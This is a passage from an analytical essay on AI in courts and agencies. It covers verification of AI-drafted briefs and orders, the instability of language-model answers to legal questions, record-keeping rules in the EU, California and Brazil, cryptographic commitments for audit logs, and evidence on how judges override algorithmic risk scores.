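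This is reasonable for checking whether a brief is right. The judge and the opponent can look up every case in it without knowing which tool the lawyer used or what the lawyer typed. Prompts can also reveal a client's confidences or a lawyer's strategy. But without the prompt, nobody can test whether the tool would give the same answer again.

Williams mainly objects that these rules require knowledge nobody has. The American Bar Association advised in 2024 that the amount of checking should depend on the tool and the task, and that lawyers can check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on the results. To follow this advice, a lawyer would need error rates for each tool on each kind of task. The New York State Bar Association has acknowledged that independent studies and benchmarks aren't available, yet legal aid programmes are supposed to track their own error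 rates.

The complaint isn't very strong for citations, because a lawyer can look up all 20 cases whatever the tool's error rate. It's much stronger for missing authorities. A lawyer who redid all of the tool's research would save no time by using it, so lawyers have to decide how far to trust the tool, and they have little evidence to base that decision on.

### Two federal judges' orders

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings that contained AI errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit in an opinion with made-up quotations and misreported case outcomes. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools in an order that misquoted the law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. In both cases, lawyers for one of the parties noticed that the ruling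 didn't match its sources.

Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked the judges whether AI was responsible. They replied in October that it was. In Neals's chambers, a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against the judge's policy. In Wingate's, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. Both judges said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

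Neals has since put his AI policy in writing. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft, and staff attach printed copies of the cited cases. The printouts are an easy and sensible remedy, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, and the reviewer can check the quotations against the text.

Wingate had also removed the faulty order from the public docket when he replaced it. He wanted to stop people relying on it, but this made it harder for outsiders to see what had gone wrong. He could have marked the order as withdrawn and left it on the docket.

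### Judicial policies in the United States and England

When the two judges wrote their letters, the federal judiciary had already sent judges interim guidance dated July 2025. The guidance tells judges not to delegate core judicial functions to AI and to check all AI-generated content themselves. The judiciary didn't publish it, and its contents became known from a letter to Grassley, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian account of a Reuters report. The 24-member task force behind the guidance has identified more than 60 issues and made 30 recommendations, and expects to present more within the next year.

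The task force's chair, the appeals judge Sidney Thomas, said that almost half of last year's appeals in the Ninth Circuit came from people without lawyers, many of whom write by hand, and that the court uses AI to turn their handwriting into readable text. He also said that three appeals courts use AI to check whether filings meet formatting and procedural rules. Staff can quickly check the AI's output in both cases. Some judges go further and use AI for legal research. Of the 112 federal judges who answered a survey that Williams cites, 30 percent do so, and more than 60 percent use at least one AI tool.

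In England, the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, dated 9 October 2026, describes a "cautious but positive" approach with strict safeguards and robust testing. According to the summary in Scottish Legal News' *England*, AI may not decide the outcome of a case or replace a judge's reasoning or assessment of evidence. The judge responsible must review, verify and approve any AI-generated material and remains accountable for it. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. A steering group must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead.

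| | US federal judiciary | England and Wales |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main document | Interim guidance, July 2025 | Position statement, October 2026, alongside separate guidance |
| Published | No; known from a letter to a senator | Yes |
| Deciding cases | Judges should not delegate core functions | AI may not determine outcomes |
| Checking | Judges verify all AI content | The responsible judge reviews, verifies and approves |
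| Testing | Task force still working; some courts use AI for clerical checks | Pilots on lower-risk tasks before wider use |

The biggest practical difference is in testing. The English pilots have covered tasks such as summarising documents, transcribing, redacting and building chronologies, and have measured how reliable the output is and how much human checking it needs. Williams finds that this evidence is missing in New York. Courts elsewhere would benefit if the judiciary published the pilots' results in full.

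England is less open about individual judgments. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025), which the position statement complements, says that judges generally don't have to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment, and that lawyers who use AI responsibly usually don't have to mention it. It advises judges against using AI for legal research they can't verify independently.

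One defence of this is that judges have never had to disclose which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and that the parties can check a judgment's citations whoever wrote it. That defence works for the kind of errors Neals and Wingate made, but not if a judge asked a chatbot which side had the better argument, read a persuasive reply and then wrote the judgment personally. Every citation could be correct, and the losing party still could not find out whether the chatbot would have favoured them on a second try.

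### Why the same question can get different answers

A language model writes one word, or part of a word, at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next word, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature, T, controls how random the choice is:

> adjusted probability of a word is proportional to (original probability)^(1/T)

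Suppose a model is about to write whether an appeals court should "affirm" or "reverse", and gives the two words probabilities of 60 and 40 percent. At a temperature of 1, these probabilities stay the same. At 0.5, the software squares them and rescales the results to add up to 100 percent, which gives about 69 and 31 percent. As the temperature approaches 0, the probability of "affirm" approaches 100 percent.

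A temperature of 0 doesn't make commercial models fully repeatable. One likely reason is rounding. A computer that keeps three digits and adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right gets 100, because each 0.4 disappears when it rounds. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 101. Models add a huge number of values, and the order can depend on which machine handles the request and how busy it is. The difference is usually too small to matter, but if two words have almost the same score, it can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the answer then continues from that different word.

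A New York judge found this kind of variation in *Matter of Weber*, a 2024 dispute over a family trust. An expert witness had used Microsoft's Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember the prompt. The judge put one investment question to Copilot on three court computers and got $949,070.97, $948,209.63 and a little more than $951,000. The differences are small, but a calculation like this should have one answer. Williams thinks trial judges shouldn't have to improvise such tests. That is fair, but this test took a few minutes and was more informative than the expert's testimony about Copilot.

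### How often legal answers change

For close legal questions, the variation can change who wins. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 federal appeals decisions with one dissenting judge. They used a model to condense each into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, and to change the names so that other models wouldn't identify the case. They then asked three leading models of the time which party should win, repeating each question 20 times at temperature 0.

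A model counted as unstable on a question if its 20 answers weren't all the same. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 percent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43 percent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 percent. The models were mostly unstable on different questions, and all three were unstable on only 24 of the 500. A user therefore can't use one model's instability to predict which questions another will give unstable answers to.

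A legal expert read pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The answers in each pair differed only in how much weight they gave the arguments. So a lawyer who checked either answer for accuracy, however carefully, would have approved it.

The judges had also split on these cases, and a good lawyer might say that either side could win, so the models' varying answers don't by themselves show that the models were bad at law. Running the question 20 times and reporting that 12 answers favoured the tenant would be a helpful description of a close case. But most people run it once and receive a confident memo for one side.

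All of these models are out of date, and later studies of other tasks have found less variation. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) used models to grade other models' answers, five times each at a temperature of 0, and the lowest rate of agreement was 95.5 percent. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), one grading model changed its verdict at least once in five passes on about 3 percent of items in one test, always on items where its average probability was within 0.1 of 0.5. Another model, in a small spot check, gave consistent verdicts on only 71 of 82 items. Grading answers is a different task from deciding lawsuits, but the finding that verdicts changed on close items fits the legal results, since Blair-Stanek and Van Durme deliberately picked close cases. An agency should expect consistent answers in its easy cases and test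 the borderline ones most.

### How many runs are enough

A few matching answers are weak evidence that a model answers consistently. Suppose a benefits agency asks a model whether a claimant qualifies, and each run on the claimant's file has a 90 percent chance of giving the usual answer. If the runs are independent, an auditor who runs the file five times has about a 59 percent chance (0.9⁵) of getting the usual answer every time and seeing no variation.

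| Number of runs | All give the usual answer, if each does so 90% of the time | All give the usual answer, if each does so 99% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 29 | 5% | 75% |

The auditor needs 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the first system give a different answer. The table also suggests that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's figures are too low, because 20 runs would usually show no change on a question where a model changes its answer one time in a hundred.

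At a rate of one in ten, if the agency ran 1,000 such files once each, about 100 claimants would get the unusual answer, and some of them would have won on another run. The agency could instead run each file five times and take the majority answer. This would be the usual answer about 99 percent of the time, at five times the cost.

Majority voting across repeated runs makes the system more consistent, but it doesn't make the usual answer correct. If the model usually misreads a rule, the vote usually discards the runs in which it got the rule right. Agencies should check whether the usual answer is right before they spend money on making it more common.

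### Sensitivity to wording

Two people rarely ask a question in the same words, so a system that always gives the same answer to one prompt may still treat similar people differently. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) points out that one study, in which models explained legal terms about as well as human experts, didn't test whether the results held across different prompts. The law professor Jonathan Choi reworded questions about how to interpret legal texts and found that the models' judgments were highly sensitive to the phrasing. Choi concluded that off-the-shelf models were unreliable for interpreting legal texts.

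*JudgeSense* (2026) separates this effect from ordinary randomness by measuring how often each of 25 AI graders agreed with itself when a request was repeated exactly and when it was reworded. Rewording reduced agreement on all four kinds of task, but the loss was large enough to matter in practice, by the paper's own standard, on only two. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) finds that an AI grader can become more stable on repeated requests while becoming less stable on reworded ones. Setting the temperature to 0 is therefore not enough to show that a system is consistent.

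Sensitivity to wording also creates an opportunity for abuse in court. A lawyer who wants a chatbot to support a reading of a contract can rephrase the question until the answer is favourable, then show the court only the last version. The opponent could try other phrasings, but would need to know the original prompt and model to show that a small change reverses the result.

Models may be steadier than people in other respects. Eric Posner and Shivam Saran, of the University of Chicago, gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that other researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Versions of the case varied in how sympathetic the defendant was and which side precedent favoured. The judges had responded to sympathy and hardly at all to precedent, whereas GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy. Various prompts did little to make it decide more like the judges.

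Someone who thinks sympathy has no place in an appeal will prefer GPT-4o's pattern, while someone who values a judge's discretion will see it as a weakness. Posner and Saran took the more critical view and called the model a formalist, meaning that it applies rules without much regard for the wider circumstances. The result comes from one case. In tests by Sadhu, Arora and Seth, models often kept the same verdict after the researchers swapped the legal authority, which is a good reason not to assume that models generally follow the law they are given.

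### Silent updates

The same prompt may go to a different system next month, because companies update models and the instructions around them, often without changing the product name. Developers can usually request either a specific dated version or the latest one. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* requested the latest version of one model and didn't record which version answered in its main runs. A separate test on the same day did record the version, and all 2,250 replies came from the same one, so the paper's results are probably fine. A court that had to explain a two-year-old answer with no recorded version couldn't go back and run a same-day test.

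Answers from legal research tools are also harder to repeat because the tools' databases change every day. If a tool gives a different answer in December than it gave in June, the model may have changed, the software may have made a different random choice, or an appeals court may have overruled the leading case in September. In the last situation, the new answer is correct, and the old one may have been correct when the lawyer relied on it. An auditor can tell these causes apart only if someone kept the prompt, the model version and the passages the tool retrieved.

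## Records that make a later audit possible

An order to disclose a system is of little use if nobody kept the version used in the decision. If a company replaces a risk tool in May and a prisoner scored by the old tool wins access in December, the prisoner's expert could spend weeks examining a program that did not produce the score.

### The snapshot proposal

The snapshot that Villasenor and Foggo want from every risk assessment has three parts:

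- general data that the tool draws on, such as the state's reoffending rate for a type of crime;
- the facts about the defendant;
- the algorithm, with all the programs and settings needed to run it.

The snapshot should also include the output if the defendant doesn't already have it. Anyone who ran the saved algorithm on the saved data years later would get the same score.

The general data behind a score, such as reoffending rates, is easy to leave out of an archive. If a tool updates those rates automatically from a court database, an auditor who reruns it with only the archived code and the defendant's answers may get a different score from the original.

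Snapshots also make it possible to compare versions of a tool. Villasenor and Foggo imagine two defendants with identical profiles, one assessed in March and the other in October, after the tool has improved. The tool rates the first as high risk and the second as medium risk. They think the first defendant would have a due process claim, because the older version was less accurate. With both snapshots, a lawyer could run the first defendant's answers through the October version and show the judge the difference.

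The defendant's data costs almost nothing to store. Villasenor and Foggo assume 100 pieces of information at 40 bytes each, or 4,000 bytes per assessment. A four-terabyte disk, which cost under $100 in 2020, could hold a billion such records. The code takes more space, but an archive needs only one copy of each version.

Deciding who should keep the snapshot is harder. The company knows its software best, but if it keeps the snapshot, a defendant would depend on the company's archive to challenge the company's product. The alternative, attaching an encrypted copy to the presentence report, seems better, although someone still has to keep the decryption keys for as long as the sentence lasts.

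Villasenor and Foggo also suggest storing the algorithm as pseudocode, a readable outline of what a program does. This would help if the source code were stored too, but storing only the pseudocode would be risky. New York's DNA program had a hidden function that departed from its published method, and pseudocode based on the published method would have omitted it.

### What to save from a language model

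An agency that uses a language model needs to save more.

| Item | What it can reveal |
| --- | --- |
| Exact model version | An update that changed the answer |
| Settings, such as temperature | A run that was more random than it should have been |
| System instructions, which the vendor or agency adds before the user's prompt | A hidden instruction that affected every case, such as "refuse if in doubt" |
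| Full prompt, with any earlier messages | A leading question |
| Retrieved documents | A search that found the wrong source, or a model that misread the right one |
| Output of every attempt | An official who tried again until the answer suited them |
| Human edits | Whether the model or a person introduced a mistake |

Suppose a benefits officer asks a model to read a claimant's file and draft a decision letter, and the letter wrongly states that the claimant turned down a job. The mistake could have been in the file. A document search could have fetched another claimant's record, or the model could have invented the job offer. The officer could have typed the mistake into the prompt or added it to the draft afterwards. The letter looks the same in all five cases, but the agency would need to fix something different in each.

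Even with a complete record, a second run may give a different answer because of random variation, but an auditor can run the saved prompt repeatedly to check whether the original answer was typical.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act will require some of these records for high-risk systems. In the courts, these are systems intended to help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a particular set of facts. Similar systems for alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration, are also high-risk.

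A system of this kind can escape the category if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence the decision. It must also do no more than one of these things:

- perform a narrow procedural task;
- improve the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment unless someone properly reviews it;
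- prepare for an assessment.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. The Act's preamble also excludes purely administrative work, such as removing names from judgments.

A transcription tool is therefore probably exempt, while a tool that applies tenancy law to an eviction case probably isn't. A tool that summarises case files is harder to classify. It prepares for the judge's work, but a judge who reads only the summary won't know if it omitted an alibi witness. A developer that relies on the exemption must document its reasons but avoids the logging duties, so it has an incentive to describe its product as preparatory. The category also depends on a system's intended use, so it fits a research tool sold to courts much better than an ordinary chatbot that a clerk uses.

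The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems work. It sets a detailed minimum only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those logs must show when someone used the system, which database it checked, what input led to a match and who verified the result. Developers of court systems have more freedom to decide which events are relevant, and some may record little more than who used the tool and when.

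Developers must keep technical documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market. But they and the organisations using the system need to keep the logs they control for only six months, unless another law sets a different period. Six months is too short for legal decisions. Houston's teachers waited three years from lawsuit to ruling, and many people don't learn that software was involved until they have a lawyer. Courts can keep logs for longer, and should keep them at least until the last appeal is over.

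These duties also do not apply yet. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amendment moved the start date for this group of high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A court that bought a research tool this year might therefore have no duty under the Act to keep the tool's logs before August 2030.

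### First drafts of police reports

California already has a narrower law in force on software that drafts police reports from body-camera recordings or an officer's dictation. The best-known product, Draft One from the police equipment company Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to turn body-camera audio into a narrative with gaps for the officer to fill in. The officer edits the text, signs a statement that they have reviewed it and copies it into the report.

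In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an investigation of the product. It found that the original draft disappeared when the officer closed the window, so nobody could tell afterwards which words came from the software. An Axon product manager had said at a public discussion that this was "by design", because the company didn't want to create "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices.

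Another Axon employee argued that officers who use a word processor don't have to save every draft either. That fairly describes ordinary practice, but a word processor doesn't write the first version. EFF replied that Draft One's text and the officer's edited text are two records with two authors. The point about headaches is weaker still, because American prosecutors have a constitutional duty to give the defence evidence that helps it, and a draft that contradicts the final report could be such evidence.

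The missing drafts matter because Draft One processes only speech, not video. If a report describes a suspect making a threatening gesture, the first draft would show whether the software or the officer added that sentence. The software may have inferred the gesture from what people said, whereas an officer who added it is claiming to have seen it and can answer questions about it in court.

Some police forces couldn't find out which reports the software had helped write. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months, because it required a disclosure in each report and could search for the words "draft one".

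California's Penal Code section 13663, in force since January 2026, requires a police report written with AI to name every AI program used. The officer must sign the report to confirm that its facts are correct. The agency must keep the first AI draft and an audit trail for as long as it keeps the report. The audit trail must identify the person who used the software and any footage that went into it.

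The California Legislature's (2025) analysis lists the state's public defenders' association as the source of the bill. The association's director, Kate Chatfield, argued in a California Senate press release that police narratives often become "the default truth" even when they contain errors. According to the same analysis, amendments narrowed the audit trail and limited some duties to first drafts. As a result, the law doesn't require a record of the model version, the settings or the prompt. A defence lawyer can compare the draft with the report and see what changed, but can't rerun the software.

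Keeping only the first draft also leaves a gap in the record. Suppose an officer generates a draft, dislikes it and generates another. The law defines the first draft as the initial text the AI produced, so the agency could keep that one and discard the second. Anything new in the second draft would then look like the officer's own writing.

When the governor signed the bill, EFF thought police would have to get Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed the product in response to new laws. Its *Draft One User Guide* announces a feature for December 2025 that keeps the original draft. The feature is off by default so that agencies can update their policies first, and it doesn't save later edits.

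One of the new settings deletes a draft when the footage behind it reaches the end of its retention period. California law requires police to keep the draft for as long as the report, which an agency may keep for longer than the footage, so using the setting could break the law. Axon warns agencies in that position not to switch it on.

The guide also describes a log entry that records the type of incident and the level of charge each time an officer requests a draft. Agencies can block the software for certain incidents, such as felonies. If a blocked officer changes "felony" to "misdemeanor" and tries again, the log will show the change.

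### Brazil's rules for courts

Brazil's National Council of Justice (CNJ), which oversees the administration of most of the country's courts but not the Supreme Court, has written the most detailed rules on judges' use of AI. Under the CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025), a judge who uses generative AI to help write a ruling may choose whether to mention it, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for statistics, monitoring and possible audits.

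The resolution also requires electronic case systems to show on their main screen which AI models they use, the version of each and the date of the list's last update. If copyright or other intellectual property rights prevent a court from depositing a system's source code in the national register, the court must instead name the system's models, databases and other components, with their versions and suppliers. Courts that develop models must keep a copy of the data used for each significant version. If the copies take up too much space, courts may delete datasets that have been outdated for at least a year.

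Like the EU, Brazil classifies the AI systems used in courts by risk. Tools that evaluate evidence or conclude how the law applies to particular facts are high-risk and need automatic logs wherever technically possible. Tools that transcribe, summarise or draft supporting text for a judge are low-risk. Brazil goes further than the EU by barring courts from basing decisions on AI that predicts reoffending from people's characteristics or behaviour, which would seem to rule out COMPAS at sentencing.

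The main weakness is that the resolution doesn't expressly require courts to keep prompts, so a record of AI use may not show what the user asked. It also tells courts to buy systems that can avoid storing prompt histories or delete them. Judges may take out private subscriptions if their court offers no suitable tool. They must report this use to the court, but the court's system can hardly log a conversation on another company's website. A year later, the CNJ's *Resolução nº 674, de 25 de março de 2026* (2026) changed the membership of the supervising committee but did not change the record-keeping rules.

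| | EU (high-risk court systems) | California (police reports) | Brazil (courts) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model version | In the developer's documentation | Program name only | Yes |
| Prompt and sources | Not specified | Footage only | Not specified |
| AI's output | Not specified | First draft | A label showing that AI produced it |
| Shortest retention period | 6 months for logs | As long as the report | 1 year for outdated datasets; none stated for usage logs |

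### Proving that nobody changed a record

The organisation that holds a log is often the one whose system is in dispute, as with Fujitsu's records of Horizon faults, so a court also needs to know that the log is genuine. *The Use of Data from Information Systems in Court Proceedings* (Bankova and Dimitrov, 2026) describes how Bulgarian courts have approached this question. In a fraud case, a Sofia court used log files and device data, with help from a technical expert, to reconstruct the order of a bank customer's actions. In an election dispute, the Constitutional Court accepted official data that it could verify, but not fragments from voting machines' memory without the matching paperwork.

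Paperwork can show where a log came from, but its owner might have edited it since. A cryptographic commitment can rule that out without making the log public. It works like a sealed envelope that an agency hands over in advance. Here is a toy version, for an agency that approves anyone with at least 50 points and wants to keep the cutoff secret:

1. The agency picks a secret random key, 7391, and writes it after the cutoff to get 507391.
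2. It puts this number through a calculation that everyone knows. Here, the calculation is to square the number and keep the middle four digits. The square is 257,445,626,881, so the result is 4562.
3. On 1 March it publishes 4562 and nothing else.
4. In September an applicant who had 52 points challenges a refusal. The agency tells the judge that the cutoff was always 55 and hands over its key.
5. The judge repeats the calculation with 557391. The square is 310,684,726,881, which gives 8472. That doesn't match the published number, so the agency's story is false.

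The key stops outsiders from working out the cutoff by trying every number from 1 to 100. The toy version is easy to cheat, because there are only 10,000 possible results and the agency could search for another key that turns 55 into 4562. Real systems use a function with about 10⁷⁷ possible results, which makes that search infeasible unless someone finds a flaw in the function. The function also accepts input of any length, so an agency can commit to a whole program or a year of logs by publishing one short string. If the records must last for decades, the agency should be ready to commit to them again with a newer function before the old one becomes weak.

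If regulators had published a commitment to the version of New York's DNA program they approved, and the laboratory had later had to open it, a defence expert could have seen that the program in use from June 2011 was different. A version number is less reliable, because it changes only if the developer changes it.

A commitment proves what the rule was, but not that the agency followed it. To prove that it did, the agency can publish commitments to the rule, the person's data and the result, along with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical proof that the rule gives that result for that data. Anyone can check the proof without learning the rule, the data or the result. Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski (2023) show how someone can commit to a rule and run it without ever disclosing it, while others verify the outcome.

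Researchers have designed similar methods for secret government work. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* reports that its tools for secret court processes run efficiently at the scale of the US federal judiciary. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* proposes records that nobody can back-date and that the public can audit even when the contents and the rules stay secret.

None of this shows that a rule is good. Idaho could have proved that it applied its care formula perfectly to every participant, and the budgets would still have been wrong. An agency can also commit to meaningless data or lose the key needed to reveal what it committed to. Everyone would then see that it couldn't produce the records, and a judge could infer that they would have counted against the agency. For large language models, proving that the model ran correctly takes far more computing than running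 it. A simple commitment to each day's logs takes little computing, so courts could start with that.

### Who should be able to read the records

Confidentiality is the best argument against saving everything. A judge's prompts may reveal more than a draft judgment would. A judge who asks for the strongest argument in favour of the landlord might have already decided, or might be testing an opinion that leans the other way. If the parties could read such prompts, they would search them for grounds of appeal. Judges might then stop asking candid questions, or ask them on their own phones, where the court keeps no record.

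Brazil avoids this by keeping the record inside the court. But a losing party who doesn't know that a judge used AI has no reason to ask for an audit. A better compromise might be to seal the prompts, publish a commitment to them, and let an appeals court or inspector open them for a specific reason, such as an invented quotation. When Senator Grassley asked two federal judges about their faulty orders, he had to rely on what they told him about their own chambers, which a sealed record would have let someone check.

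American law protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients, and separately protects much of what lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. A single prompt to an AI system may contain both, so lawyers shouldn't have to hand prompts over routinely. They should still keep them in the client's file, because a client who loses over a missed precedent may need to show what the lawyer asked. Expert witnesses have a weaker claim to secrecy because the other side is entitled to test their methods. The expert in *Matter of Weber*, who couldn't remember the prompt given to Copilot, should have saved it.

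Prompts and retrieved files also contain medical histories, addresses and the names of children, and someone could steal any stored copy. European data protection law bars organisations from keeping personal data longer than they need it. This is a reason to limit how long records are kept, rather than to keep none. The period could run until nobody can challenge the decision any more, which may be decades for a long prison sentence. When a court seals or erases a case, the AI records should be sealed or erased too. Axon's system deletes drafts when an agency expunges a report, but it also deletes the whole original draft when the agency seals only part of a case and redacts the narrative, which seems excessive.

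Storage is a minor problem by comparison. If the record of each use of a research tool takes up a megabyte, mostly for the retrieved cases, the $100 disk from 2020 would hold four million records.

The model is much harder to preserve. A commercial language model stays on its developer's servers, and developers retire old versions, so Villasenor and Foggo's assumption that someone could archive the algorithm may not hold. A court might then have a complete record of the prompt but be unable to rerun it on the same model. The court could use a model that anyone can download and store its own copy, though that may mean accepting a weaker model. It could also require the vendor, by contract, to keep each version available for as long as people can appeal.

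If the vendor refuses, the court can at least ask it to give notice before it withdraws a version. Parties to cases under appeal could then run their tests and save the answers while that version is still available.

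## Whether human reviewers catch errors

Even perfect records help only after something has gone wrong, so to stop mistakes earlier, most courts rely on a person to read the software's output and make the final decision. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed the use of a secret formula in *Loomis* partly because judges could disagree with it, and England's judiciary requires the responsible judge to review anything an AI tool produces. Both approaches depend on the judge noticing when the software is wrong.

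A reviewer can fail by accepting a bad recommendation or by overruling a good one. Critics mostly worry about the first, but the best evidence from real courts concerns the second, because judges often overrule risk scores.

### How often judges overrule scores

The Intercept (2020) reported that in 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in decisions before trial. For defendants with low or moderate scores, the law recommended release without money bail, a sum a defendant must pay to leave jail. According to a brief from the American Constitution Society (2018), release rates for these defendants would have risen from 63 to 100 percent if judges had always followed the tool, but they rose by four percentage points.

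The law professor Megan Stevenson was the first to study this reform. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, then looked at the bail decisions themselves. A court officer would phone the judge and describe the case, and the judge would decide within a few minutes. Judges could already get the risk level before June 2011, so the new recommendation told them nothing new about the defendant. But the share of low- and moderate-risk defendants who got bail without money still rose by about 15 points, from a base of roughly 30 percent. (Release rates probably rose less because many people had been paying their bail anyway.)

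Albright's explanation is that elected judges who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The evidence for this is fairly good, because bail without money increased about as much for people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, whom any judge would have recognised as low-risk without help. Some judges had ignored the risk levels before 2011, which complicates the comparison, so Albright's 2025 revision puts the effect of the recommendation alone at 30 to 40 percent for defendants near the cutoff.

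A judge who follows a recommendation because it is safer for the judge isn't checking whether it is right. Elections seem to encourage this. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before the vote, judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of misconduct by released defendants hardly changed. A change in the tool's accuracy presumably doesn't explain the judges' behavior.

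Kentucky's judges also responded unevenly. The recommendation raised the rate of non-monetary bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. Albright calculates that if judges had followed the tool automatically, 94.8 percent of white defendants and 91.5 percent of Black defendants would have received such bail. The actual figures were 46 and 36.7 percent, so the judges' discretion widened the racial gap from 3.3 to 9.3 points.

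Most of the difference in how judges responded to the recommendation for Black and white defendants came from differences between judges. Judges who saw more Black defendants were less likely to follow the recommendation for any defendant. An auditor who only checked whether each judge treated Black and white defendants alike would have missed most of this difference.

Judges in Virginia had risk scores when they sentenced people for felonies. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that the scores brought no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. An earlier version of the paper reports that judges did respond to the scores, giving longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores, although they seemed to use the scores less over time. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review of the research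 notes that a defendant's age, job, marital status and race all predicted judges' departures from the advice, and that Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied.

Some of the departures from the risk scores may have been legitimate, because a sentencing judge may care about punishment as well as risk. Bail is easier to study because in many places judges must by law consider only whether the defendant will miss court or commit a crime.

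### Whether overruling improves decisions

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tests whether judges are right when they overrule a tool, with data on 37,855 bail cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overruled 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain.

A strict judge will have fewer released defendants who miss court or get arrested simply because the judge releases fewer people. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 out of 100 defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 with the lowest scores. The judge has chosen worse if more of the judge's 80 than of the algorithm's miss court or get arrested.

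The judge detained some of the 80 defendants the algorithm would have released, so nobody knows what they would have done if freed. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used those judges' cases to estimate roughly how such defendants behave when free. Where no judge was quite that lenient, they extrapolated from the most lenient judges.

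"Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion" reports that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled its recommendations, while the other 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of the judges did no better than if they had picked which recommendations to overrule at random. On average, the judges' choices raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

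The weaker judges gave too much weight to factors that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk people after a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, the better judges said they put more weight on mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail.

The judges got most of their information from a written report. It included details that the tool didn't use, such as a full description of the charges and any concerns noted by a pretrial officer, and the better judges seem to have used these details well. The judges usually decided before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes and which the prosecutor almost never attended. A parole board that interviews a prisoner for an hour might do better, or it might just collect more unhelpful details, such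 as an out-of-state address.

The tool can also be less accurate than the judge. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges used the Public Safety Assessment, the nine-factor score with the published formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a later analysis in which the tool's recommendations alone were wrong more often than judges deciding without them, mostly because the tool recommended cash bail for people who didn't need it. Judges there who ignored the tool were therefore probably helping defendants.

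### Why an average effect near zero proves little

Dane County was also the site of the first randomised field trial of a risk score with real judges. Court staff calculated the score for every case but showed it to the judge in only some, chosen essentially at random (Imai and colleagues, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, 2020). The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a signature (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2024).

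In the trial of 1,891 cases, judges who saw the tool's recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but made about as many mistakes of each kind as judges who didn't see them. The 70 percent figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges would have made many of the same decisions without it.

This result is typical. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges' decisions. One analysis they cite pooled 22 studies and found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. They see no evidence that judges rely too much on the scores, and think this should ease fears of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice without checking it.

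A judge who overrules half of a tool's recommendations to detain is clearly not approving them automatically, but the overrides don't show that the judge is overruling the right ones. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, 100 of them wrong, and three reviewers each check all 1,000.

| | Override rate | Wrong advice corrected | Right advice overruled | Mistakes left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
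| Approves everything | 0% | 0 of 100 | 0 of 900 | 100 |
| Reads the files | 12% | 60 of 100 | 60 of 900 | 100 |
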